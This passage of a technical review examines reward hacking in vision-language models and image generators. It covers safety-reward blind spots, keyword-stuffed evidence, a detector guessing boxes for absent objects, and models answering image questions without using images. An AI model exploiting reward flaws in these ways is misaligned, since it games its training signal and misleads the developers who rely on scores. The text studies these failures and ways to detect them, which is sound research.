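In another set of runs, the team added ambiguous questions. Hacking under R1 rose from 42.6% to 48.1% at 2B and from 33.2% to 39.3% at 4B. Under R2 it rose at all four sizes, by 3.3 to 5.1 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the rewards have blind spots at the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. The points R1 gives for ambiguous questions make this almost certain for R1, but the figures don't show how far the blind spot extends beyond those questions. Ambiguous questions made up 182 of the 512 test questions. If the 2B model's hacking rate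 under R1 stayed at 42.6% on the other questions, a rate of 58% on the ambiguous ones would explain the whole increase. R2 already favours answering ambiguous questions, so the smaller increase under R2 may only mean that these questions are harder.

### Whether training created the failures

To separate new failures from inherited ones, Yao and colleagues use the measure described earlier, which they call the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR):

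NRFR = P(trained output is hacking | r(trained output) > r(starting output)),

where r is the reward used in training. It is the hacking rate among questions on which the trained model earns more than the starting model did. At both 2B and 32B, under R1 and R2, NRFR was higher than the overall hacking rate. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that training actively creates failures.

But the starting output may have been unsound too. In this hypothetical test of 100 questions, training creates no failures.

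| Outputs before and after training | Reward rose | Reward did not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking both times | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Sound both times | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The overall hacking rate is 40%, and NRFR is 48% (24/50). A reward can easily rise without a change in quality. For example, shortening a needless refusal from 30 words to eight cuts the length penalty by 0.22 points, and the shorter refusal then counts as a newly rewarded failure in NRFR.

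A high NRFR still suggests a problem with the reward. To count new failures, the team would have to run the same judge on the starting outputs and find the questions where a sound output became a hack. They should also count the questions where a hack became a sound output, because a training run that breaks ten answers and repairs thirty is a net improvement. With 320 test questions, both counts would take little work.

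The side-by-side scores are better evidence, despite the problems with the judge. Under R1, the 2B model's average score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose, so training probably made its outputs worse. Under R2, NRFR was again above the overall hacking rate at 2B and 32B, yet the average score rose by about 0.2 points at both sizes. NRFR can therefore be high even when training helps overall.

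### Checking visual evidence by keyword

The hacking rate was higher under R3 than under R2 at all four model sizes, even though R3 uses more information about the picture. The differences were small, from 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about seven to eleven test questions, and any one of them could be due to chance. Their consistent direction is some evidence for a real effect, but the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard ones could have affected the results at every size. The gap was largest when the team included ambiguous questions, with the 2B model's rate at 36.7% under R3 and 30.6% under R2.

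R3's evidence terms could reward false answers and penalize accurate ones. Suppose the reference answer is "The dog has no collar", and the list for the picture includes a dog, a sofa and a window. The program ignores words of one or two letters, including "no", so the evidence terms give "The dog has a collar" the same score as the reference answer. Only R2's word-overlap term separates the two, by about 0.3 points. Adding the sofa and the window to the false answer raises its evidence score further. An accurate answer that says "couch" instead of "sofa" loses points because "couch" appears on neither list.

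Yao and colleagues blame the reward given for mentioning objects, which encourages keyword stuffing. But the penalty for unlisted words can be twice as large as that reward, and it discourages the model from explaining things in its own words. Training with each term alone would show which one was responsible.

Yao and colleagues then tested a version of R3 for chart questions in which a VLM checked the evidence. An answer gained 1 point if the VLM judged it grounded in the picture, gained 0.25 if partially grounded and lost 1 if not grounded. The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with R2. They conclude that visual evidence in a reward helps only if the verifier is reliable and otherwise does harm.

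This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the verifier and the type of question. It used the keyword check on safety questions and the VLM check on chart questions. Charts have definite values that an answer can cite, so evidence may be easier to reward there with any verifier. The keyword version also included the penalty for unlisted words, and the VLM version had no similar penalty. A proper comparison would use both verifiers on both kinds of question.

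Another problem with the 8.5% figure is that the 235-billion-parameter model that checked evidence during chart training was also the evaluator. A policy trained on its judgments could learn to write evidence that this particular model accepts, and the measured hacking rate would fall whether or not the chart supported that evidence. People or an unrelated VLM would need to grade the final answers. An unrelated VLM may not be reliable either, since Gumbsch and colleagues found that theirs rewarded a robot that never completed its task.

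The charts also supplied the example in which a reward for format alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Comparing these ratios makes the mismatch look more exact than it is, because a reward that starts near zero can multiply many times, whereas a model that starts at 80% accuracy can't improve more than 1.25-fold. Yao and colleagues also divide the gain in accuracy by the gain in reward, which gives 0.172 for the format reward and 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that check the answer. But this number depends on how the rewards are scaled, since doubling every reward would halve it without changing the model. The judge's average score is more informative. It fell under the format reward while accuracy rose slightly, so the answers seem to have become worse in ways that checking the final value doesn't detect.

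### Which algorithm learns the template fastest

Yao and colleagues used the extreme reward to compare three training algorithms: GRPO, DAPO (the GRPO variant mentioned earlier) and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group but doesn't divide by the spread. They used models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with separate sets of 500 questions for training and testing.

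GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53%, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell with model size, from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, slightly below GRPO's. On benign questions, RLOO made 86.1% of the 8B model's outputs worse than the starting model's. The team recommends GRPO when developers aren't sure of their reward.

They suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose the template gets a reward of 5 and the other seven outputs in its group get −1. RLOO gives the template an advantage of 6, while GRPO, which normalises rewards, gives it 2.65. A smaller advantage usually means slower learning, although common optimisers partly compensate for this. But DAPO normalises rewards in the same way as GRPO and did no better than RLOO at 2B, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The RLOO runs also differed in putting the KL penalty in the reward rather than in the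 loss.

GRPO may also look robust because it had learned less by the end of training. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. When the highest-scoring output is useless, slow learning does less harm in a fixed number of steps, but it would be a disadvantage with a good reward. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, or at equal KL divergence from the starting model, would distinguish resistance to hacking from slow learning.

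The result may not carry over to subtler biases. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which shrinks a gap of 6 points but enlarges tiny gaps, such as those between the scores of similar pictures. It could therefore be safer against a blatant exploit but riskier when the reward slightly favours saturated colour.

### Boxes that cost nothing

A model can exploit a checker even when the checker compares outputs directly with correct answers about the picture. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to detect objects. The prompt lists objects to look for, some of which aren't in the picture, and the model writes the coordinates of a box around each one it finds.

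The first rewards were two standard measures of object detection, AP50 and mAP. Both use average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. AP50 accepts a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. mAP averages the results over that threshold and several stricter ones. Both measures also average over object categories.

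The flaw was that the standard software leaves out of the score any category that has no correct box in the picture. If the prompt mentions a zebra, a box labelled "zebra" may earn reward when the picture contains one and isn't penalized when it doesn't. The best policy is therefore to guess a box for every category in the prompt.

Trained this way, the model wrote longer and longer lists of boxes, especially without a KL penalty. Many of the boxes were exact duplicates. The way AP treats errors may explain why training didn't remove them. For each level of recall, AP uses the best precision the model achieves at that level or any higher one, so once the model has listed every real object, wrong boxes further down the list don't lower the score. Duplicates added after that point don't raise the reward, so they fail the first condition of the three-condition test. Guesses about absent objects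 meet that condition because they raise the reward on average.

Shen and colleagues multiplied mAP by a penalty for extra boxes:

s = min(1, number of correct boxes / number of predicted boxes).

If a picture contains two objects and the model has found both, one extra box cuts the reward by a third. The next table compares the rewards on a filtered part of COCO, a common detection dataset, and on OVDEval, a harder benchmark.

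| Reward in training | COCO, mAP | COCO, precision | COCO, recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP lowered mAP in the test from 14.2 to 11.8. This could happen because the test computes mAP over the whole dataset. Every category appears in some picture, so the software scores all of them, and a box around a zebra that isn't there counts as an error. If performance on this test is the true reward, the result meets Laidlaw's definition of hacking. It is also stronger evidence than most of the safety results, because it relies on counting boxes and doesn't need a VLM to judge the outputs.

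The penalty worked well, but it doesn't remove the flaw because it depends only on the total number of boxes. If a picture contains ten people and the model finds six, the model can add four boxes for absent objects without losing reward. Counting absent categories as errors would address the cause directly. The penalty also requires annotators to have marked every object in the picture, since it punishes correct boxes for objects they missed.

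Shen and colleagues noticed that the model trained with the penalty first reasoned about which objects were present and then drew the boxes, which they call an "aha moment". This strategy makes sense under the new reward, but the evidence for it is a few examples, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the improvement.

Other checks on boxes have similar gaps. The survey by Wang and colleagues mentions models that learned to draw boxes one pixel wide or as large as the whole picture, which raised their hit rate without making them better at locating anything. One remedy is a penalty on box size. Another is to require a closer overlap with the correct box as training proceeds, so that a crude box stops earning reward once the policy can do better.

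### Asking about the picture before rewarding the answer

Bounding boxes are easy to compare with an answer key, but most visual evidence isn't in that form. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) converts it into short questions with definite answers. This method, PEARL, is one way to address the problem of keyword rewards, because listing every object in the picture doesn't help a policy that has to give an angle in degrees.

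For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the visual facts needed to solve it. Training then has four steps:

1. The policy answers the checklist five times, without solving the main problem, and a program marks the answers.
2. If every answer is wrong, the policy doesn't attempt the main problem at that step. This is the gate.
3. Otherwise, it attempts the problem five times, and GRPO calculates the advantages from the final answers as usual.
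4. The method multiplies those advantages by min(p, 0.5), where p is the average share of checklist questions that the policy got right.

The checklist answers also earn a reward of their own, with a weight of 0.1 in the loss.

The gate is weak because it closes only when p is exactly zero. Four checklist questions and five attempts produce 20 answers. If the policy guessed each one independently with a one-in-four chance of being right, all 20 would be wrong only 0.3% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the gate would close more often than that, but a single correct guess is always enough to open it. The multiplier in step 4 limits the update more. When 10% of the checklist answers are right, a problem has a fifth of the maximum influence.

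Neither mechanism distinguishes a grounded solution from a guess at the same problem. The policy answers the checklist in separate attempts, and all five solutions get the same multiplier. If the policy reads the diagram correctly for the checklist and then solves the problem from the text alone, the solution still earns full credit. PEARL can, however, train the policy to read images better and shift the main training towards problems whose pictures it reads correctly.

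The results fit this reading. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average scores on six benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| With the checklist reward | 45.8 |
| With better filtering of training problems and no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| With the gate and the multiplier | 47.9 |

The gate and the multiplier together account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points gained over GRPO. Another run, with the weight of the checklist reward set to zero, averaged 44.8. According to the method's formula, that run still had the gate and the multiplier, so they seem to do little unless the policy is also learning to answer the checklist.

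The most relevant improvement was on a version of the MathVerse benchmark that removes the textual cues and leaves the information in the picture. PEARL scored 50.8% and GRPO 46.4%. A policy that had only become better at guessing from text would have few cues to use on these problems. PEARL also helped on newer and larger models. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 62.0% before training, 61.1% after GRPO and 63.5% after PEARL.

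Zhang and colleagues also classified the mistakes that Qwen made on a mathematics benchmark before and after ordinary GRPO training. Mistakes in reasoning became much rarer, but mistakes in reading the picture stayed about as common. They call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a failure to improve. The 2B model's outputs under R1, by contrast, got worse on average.

The policy could answer some checklist questions without looking at the picture. GPT-4.1 may base questions on the text of the problem as well as on the picture, and because all the questions appear in one prompt, the wording of one can give away the answer to another. Running each checklist with a blank picture and discarding the questions that the policy still gets right would remove most of these. When the researchers generated more numerous and detailed questions from a full description of each picture, the average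 score fell from 47.9 to 45.5, perhaps because many of the extra questions had nothing to do with the problem.

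## How dataset bias and reward hacking are related

A policy can answer some of PEARL's checklist questions from their wording alone. This is a small case of dataset bias, a pattern in the data that predicts the label without being what the label should record. It is tempting to see reward hacking as the result of optimising hard against biased data. That argument needs four premises:

1. A surface feature predicts the label in the training data.
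2. The reward model, or the policy itself, learns to use the feature.
3. The policy can change the feature without changing the quality of its output.
4. Optimisation pushes the feature beyond the range in which it predicted the label.

### Questions that give away their answers

The best-documented surface features come from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released an early dataset with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that the first few words of a question often predicted the answer. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that started with "Do you see a" gave 87%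 accuracy.

The 87% comes from how people wrote the questions. They were looking at the picture as they wrote, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

Newer datasets still contain such patterns. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a simple classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly from the question text, because its makers had created unanswerable questions by removing options or using templates. In part of another benchmark, the picture alone was enough to tell them apart, because masking had left visible traces. POVID's irrelevant details arose in much the same way.

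A pattern that predicts the label may also be a fact about the world. For every question, Goyal and colleagues tried to find a similar picture with a different answer. Their workers chose from 24 candidates and found nothing suitable for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small or absent from the other pictures, and sometimes the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. A model that answers "yellow" when the banana is hard to see is using knowledge that people also use.

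### Whose taste a preference score records

Labels in image preference data are a matter of taste, so it is harder to say which patterns are biases. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the choices in *Pick-a-Pic* through a web app they advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users wrote their own prompts and picked the better of two pictures. The paper's training set had 583,747 examples from 4,375 people, or about 133 each on average. A later version has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

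The app kept the winning picture on screen and replaced the loser, so one attractive picture could win several pairs in a row. Any incidental feature it had would count each time. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training, which limits this effect.

Users usually preferred pictures made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with 3. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, but high settings often deepen colours and increase contrast too. A scorer trained on these choices could therefore learn to reward deeper colours. Kirstain and colleagues didn't measure this, but they noticed that PickScore, their scorer, sometimes rated a prettier picture above one that matched the prompt better.

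The data behind HPS are less well documented. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes 25,205 choices between Stable Diffusion images, collected from the Stable Foundation Discord community. It calls this dataset version 2, but *FestDPO* reports about 798,000 choices for version 2, so the smaller figure probably belongs to an earlier release. The prompts in version 2's benchmark are split equally among animation, concept art, painting and photography. Neither paper reports which styles people preferred.

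Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores images for beauty. Developers have used it both to filter training pictures and to grade generated ones. The ratings it was trained on came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score art from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Among realist works, 634 of 10,733 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. The threshold was met by 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and one of 762 by Picasso.

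At New York's Metropolitan Museum, no work from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored even 6 on the predictor. This comparison doesn't separate culture from medium, because the predictor also gave low scores to European sculpture and decorative arts. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour flat, figurative works.

They also found that pictures were more likely to pass the threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Captions can't show whether the predictor responds to the people or to something else in those pictures. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits this predictor along with PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and argues that the scorers favour fidelity.

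### From the data into the model

A model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data. Goyal and colleagues tested this by expanding the dataset with similar pictures that had different answers, which produced VQA v2. The entropy of the answers within each question type, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average.

MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, was trained on the original data and scored 60.4% on the original test data but 54.2% on the balanced test data. A model that received only the questions lost about as much, falling from 48.2% to 41.4%. Harder pictures can't explain that model's drop, though they may have contributed to MCB's, because each new picture closely resembled its partner. After training on the full balanced data, MCB recovered to 59.1%.

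A more direct test is to count how often a model gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair. Another model, HieCoAtt, did so in 59.9% of pairs, although the correct answers almost always differed. Training on balanced data reduced the rate to 49.4%.

In VQA v2, the training and test questions still had similar answer patterns. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this similarity. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "white" was a common answer to "What color is the" in training, the test answers might mostly be "black". They called the new split VQA-CP, for changing priors.

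| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 64.4 | 19.4 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

SAN and MCB both took the images as input, yet they did worse than random guessing on yes/no questions. Difficulty can't explain this, so the answers they had learned from the training questions must have biased them toward wrong answers.

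VQA-CP is still a harsh test of whether a model uses the picture. When most plates in the training data are white and the plate in the picture is in shadow, "white" is the best guess. VQA-CP makes answers that were common in training rare in the test set, without signalling the change to the model, so it penalises sensible guesses as well as ignoring the picture.

### Current models without pictures

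Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the test without pictures on much stronger models. They sent the usual benchmark questions but left out the images and didn't mention that they were missing. Their mirage score is

accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The four models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the six benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, test general understanding of pictures or videos. The other three, VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

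The mirage score doesn't correct for chance. VQA-RAD's questions are yes/no, so a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. A fairer measure subtracts the chance accuracy c from both numbers, giving (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c). Asadi and colleagues report enough data to calculate this for three of the benchmarks. The next table assumes chance levels of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro, based on the number of answer options in each.

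| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

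With Gemini-2.5-Pro included, the average over these benchmarks falls from 63% to 47% after the correction. Asadi and colleagues also say that in every case the model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Two of Gemini-3-Pro's mirage scores in the table are slightly below 50%, perhaps because the counts come from a different run.

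### Guessing, memory and knowledge

Chance therefore explains part of the effect, but GPT-5.1 still keeps roughly half of its above-chance accuracy. *MMGist* (2026) attributes similar results to world knowledge and to wording that leaves only one plausible answer. In its text-only test, scores were 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU.

Memorised test questions may also contribute. When given no images, Gemini-3-Pro did better if the instructions named the benchmark. The name could help it recall particular questions, or only the kind of answer that is usually correct on that benchmark.

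Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Memory of the test can't explain this result, because Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark existed. The model must have learned patterns in the questions and options that carried over from the training set to the test. The comparison favours it, though, because it trained on this benchmark's own questions.

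Asadi and colleagues suspect that ordinary guessing doesn't fully explain how models answer without the image. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that a model answering as if it had the image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the instructions to guess also asked for a written reason, and a warning about missing evidence might make a model choose answers more cautiously.

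*Mirage Probes* (2026) looked inside two open VLMs and found signs of two mechanisms. In some cases the model's internal state resembled its state when a picture is present, and in others the model seemed to rely on the text alone.

On some newer benchmarks, models score poorly with the text alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) and 6.6% without the pictures and videos. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four in all three, so most of these passes look like luck. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports 30.0% accuracy from the answer options alone, about five points above chance. Reliance on images can vary as much within one benchmark as between benchmarks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail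 at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 points on some tasks, but Gemma4-31B still scored 100% on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

### What happens when researchers remove the easy questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

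These figures overstate the share of flawed questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The method would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers.

The overlap between models also suggests that many of MicroVQA's questions contain weak clues, which different models use with different success. If a quarter of the questions instead gave away the answer to every model, and the models guessed independently at the rest, each would score 40% without images, close to their actual average. But the method would then remove only 62% of the questions, not the 77% it actually removed.

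On the remaining 240 questions of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from guessing. The selection itself could cause this, because the model's guess from the text was wrong on every remaining question, so it fails whenever it repeats that guess. With so few questions, the result could also be chance.

Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, two models that had been 0.4 points apart swapped places, which means little. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to one point behind.

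A stricter rule removes much less. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deleted a question if a group of models averaged at least two thirds of the available score without the image, or if every model answered it correctly with the image. Together, these two conditions removed 30.0% of the questions across 43 benchmarks. One lucky guess isn't enough to remove a question under this rule, but the models and benchmarks were also different, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

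### What the policy can change

Nothing so far shows that a policy could increase the feature that earns the reward. A policy can learn that questions starting with "Do you see a" are usually answered "yes". But the question is part of the input, so the policy can't make more questions start that way, and its gain is limited to the questions it receives.

In preference data, the favoured feature is part of the output, so a policy can add it for every prompt, for example by writing longer answers or making pictures more colourful. Biased preference data therefore leads to reward hacking more directly than biased questions with an answer key. The generator that wrote the requested number of turtles above the wrong number of turtles shows that an output can have such a feature and still be wrong.

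The features that a biased score rewards can't always be separated from the quality of the output. A longer answer often contains more facts, and higher guidance can bring a picture closer to its prompt while deepening its colours. If the easiest way to strengthen a feature also improves the output, training on a biased score will help at first, as HPS training seems to have done for the smaller Janus-Pro.

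### Optimisation beyond the data

Training with a reward exaggerates a pattern that imitation would only reproduce. A model that copies the answer frequencies in the first VQA dataset, without using the image, answers "tennis" to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is". A policy that is rewarded for each correct answer, and also has no access to the image, gets the most reward by answering "tennis" every time.

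VQA-CP itself later became an example of optimising a measure too hard. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the answer frequencies in its test set were roughly the reverse of those in its training set. They wrote a program that ignored the picture and drew random answers, favouring those that were rare in training for the same type of question. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than every published method in their comparison.

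They also trained a model with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the picture had been swapped for a random one. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength. The last column gives accuracy on held-out questions with the same answer patterns as the training data.

| λ | VQA-CP test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, other than yes/no and number | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
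| 0 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

When λ increased from 5 to 12, the overall test score rose by four points, but accuracy fell on the held-out questions and on open-ended questions, which are hard to answer by luck. For most published methods, researchers had also used the test set to choose settings, so they were optimising against the benchmark much as a policy optimises against a reward. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) found that methods meant to make models look at the right part of a picture had instead raised accuracy through a general regularising effect.

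Mild optimisation may never be strong enough to cause harm. Kirstain and colleagues generated several pictures for each prompt, varying the random noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning", then used PickScore to select one. People preferred the selected picture to the generator's ordinary one 71.4% of the time, even though PickScore is biased towards looks over accuracy.

A larger problem for the premise is that a prediction can also fail within its usual range. Suppose the people who made the winning pictures in a dataset were good at composition and also liked rich colour. Colour then predicts which picture wins, but adding an ordinary amount of it to a badly composed picture raises the score without fixing the composition. The argument requires only that optimisation break the link between the feature and quality, and going beyond the data is one way that can happen.

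### Bias and hacking without each other

Reward hacking doesn't require biased data. Perfect annotations would not have stopped the object detector from drawing boxes for absent zebras, because the fault was in the scoring rule. The same is true of rewards that count keywords.

Models can also learn a bias without a reward. The VQA models of 2016 and the language model that answered questions about X-rays learned from labelled answers. Supervised training also optimises a score, its loss, but that loss is lowest when the model matches the data, so a biased result reflects the data. A learned reward, by contrast, can be highest for an output that appears nowhere in the data.

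Image generators can acquire a bias from both their training data and a reward model. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor had selected, so the predictor's biases could shape the generator before any reinforcement learning. If a developer later uses the same predictor as a reward, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already favors images the predictor scores highly. Comparing the generator before and after reinforcement learning would then not reveal the part of the bias that came from the original data.

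### A model that is always right and never looks

Suppose a developer trains a VLM on 1,000 questions about pictures and rewards each correct answer. After training, the model answers all 1,000 correctly, but it gives the same answers when someone swaps the pictures. Is this reward hacking?

The argument for calling it hacking is that the developer wanted a model that could read pictures and used the questions to train and measure that ability. The model earns the maximum reward but may lack the ability. If the developer adds a second picture to each question, one for which the correct answer is different, as Goyal and colleagues did, the model will get one of every two wrong. Any description it gives of the picture is invented, even when the answer is right.

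The opposing case is that ignoring the picture is a failure to generalise rather than a case of reward hacking, because the reward was correct for every answer. Under the three-condition test, ignoring the picture doesn't raise the reward, since a model that looked and answered correctly would score the same. The fault lies in the choice of questions, which meant that training didn't favour looking over guessing.

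The argument against calling this reward hacking is stronger if the model could never read pictures, because training then took nothing away. If the starting model read pictures fairly well and the trained one no longer does, the model got worse while its score rose. Under Laidlaw's definition, that is hacking, provided that reading pictures is the true reward and the score correlated with it to begin with. The 1,000 correct answers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one occurred.

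## What tests for reward hacking can establish

Adding more questions from the same source may not help distinguish a model that reads pictures from one that ignores them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains that, under the usual training loss, the gap between a model that ignores every picture and the best possible model is only the information about the answer that the picture adds to the question. If the questions give away most of the answers, this gap is close to zero.

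To tell such models apart, researchers have to change the scorer, the input, the output or the stage of training. The table compares five ways of doing this. A positive result is one that points to reward hacking.

| Test | What a positive result shows | One way it misleads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a reward not used in training | The gain is specific to the training score | The second scorer may be the one that is wrong | One more scoring pass |
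| Blind human comparison | People prefer the starting model's outputs without knowing which they are | Raters have biases too, and may miss errors | Hundreds of judgments per comparison |
| Altering one feature | The feature raises the score | The edit may change something else as well | Careful editing and one more scoring pass |
| Removing the image | The model can answer these questions without it | The model may still use the image when it has it | A second run of the test |
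| Comparing the same item before and after training | The bad output is new for that item | Two samples from an unchanged model also differ | Generating and grading everything twice |

### Agreement among scorers

Suppose three scorers each rate the better of two pictures higher 80% of the time, and all three rate the same picture higher. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that this picture is better are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are 4 to 1, because the second and third scorers add no information.

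The image scorers HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all start from CLIP. If CLIP represents a hand with six fingers much like a hand with five, none of them can easily give the six-fingered hand a lower score. HPS and PickScore also learned from the choices of people reached through online communities such as Discord, who may share a taste for rich colour. When both scores rise during training, the cause could be better pictures or a shared bias.

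Disagreement between related scorers is more informative than agreement. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone, its HPS fell, and a flaw shared by both scorers can't explain that drop.

Averaging several reward models reduces the effect of each one's quirks. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites experiments by Coste and colleagues in which averaging substantially reduced overoptimisation. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. A developer can look for such a bias by raising the saturation of a few hundred pictures and checking which scores go up.

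### People and stronger models as evaluators

A large VLM is often a better check than a CLIP-based scorer because it may detect details the scorer misses. It is still a proxy for human judgment, and its verdicts can be wrong in a consistent direction. The survey by Wang and colleagues points out that a policy trained on a model's verdicts learns that model's approximation of what people value, including its blind spots. An evaluation that relies on a model's verdicts also inherits that model's blind spots.

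An evaluator also loses some of its independence when developers use it to choose between runs, as researchers did with the VQA-CP test set.

The most useful evidence about an evaluator is how often it agrees with people on the trained policy's outputs. Agreement on ordinary outputs can be high even if the evaluator badly misjudges the feature that the policy has learned to exaggerate, because ordinary outputs rarely contain much of that feature.

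When the goal is to make pictures that people like, the most direct test is to have people compare the pictures. The comparison should be blind and in random order, since raters who know which picture came from the newer model may favour it.

Human comparisons are slow because it takes many of them to detect a small preference. If people truly prefer the starting model's pictures 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If they prefer them 60% of the time, it needs about 200. Comparing long written answers takes even longer because raters have to check each claim against the picture.

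### PreferenceHack

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark of wrong answers with features that judges tend to like. It has six parts, each with 80 example pairs for adapting a judge and 920 for testing it. The three text-only parts pair a good summary with a long, repetitive one, a good reply with an unhelpful list, and a good answer with a flattering rewrite that leaves out the useful information.

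The other three parts use pictures from the SugarCrepe dataset, which has a correct and an incorrect caption for each picture. The incorrect caption might give the wrong colour or number of objects. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the incorrect captions to make them longer, more like a list, or more upbeat. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge preferred the correct caption.

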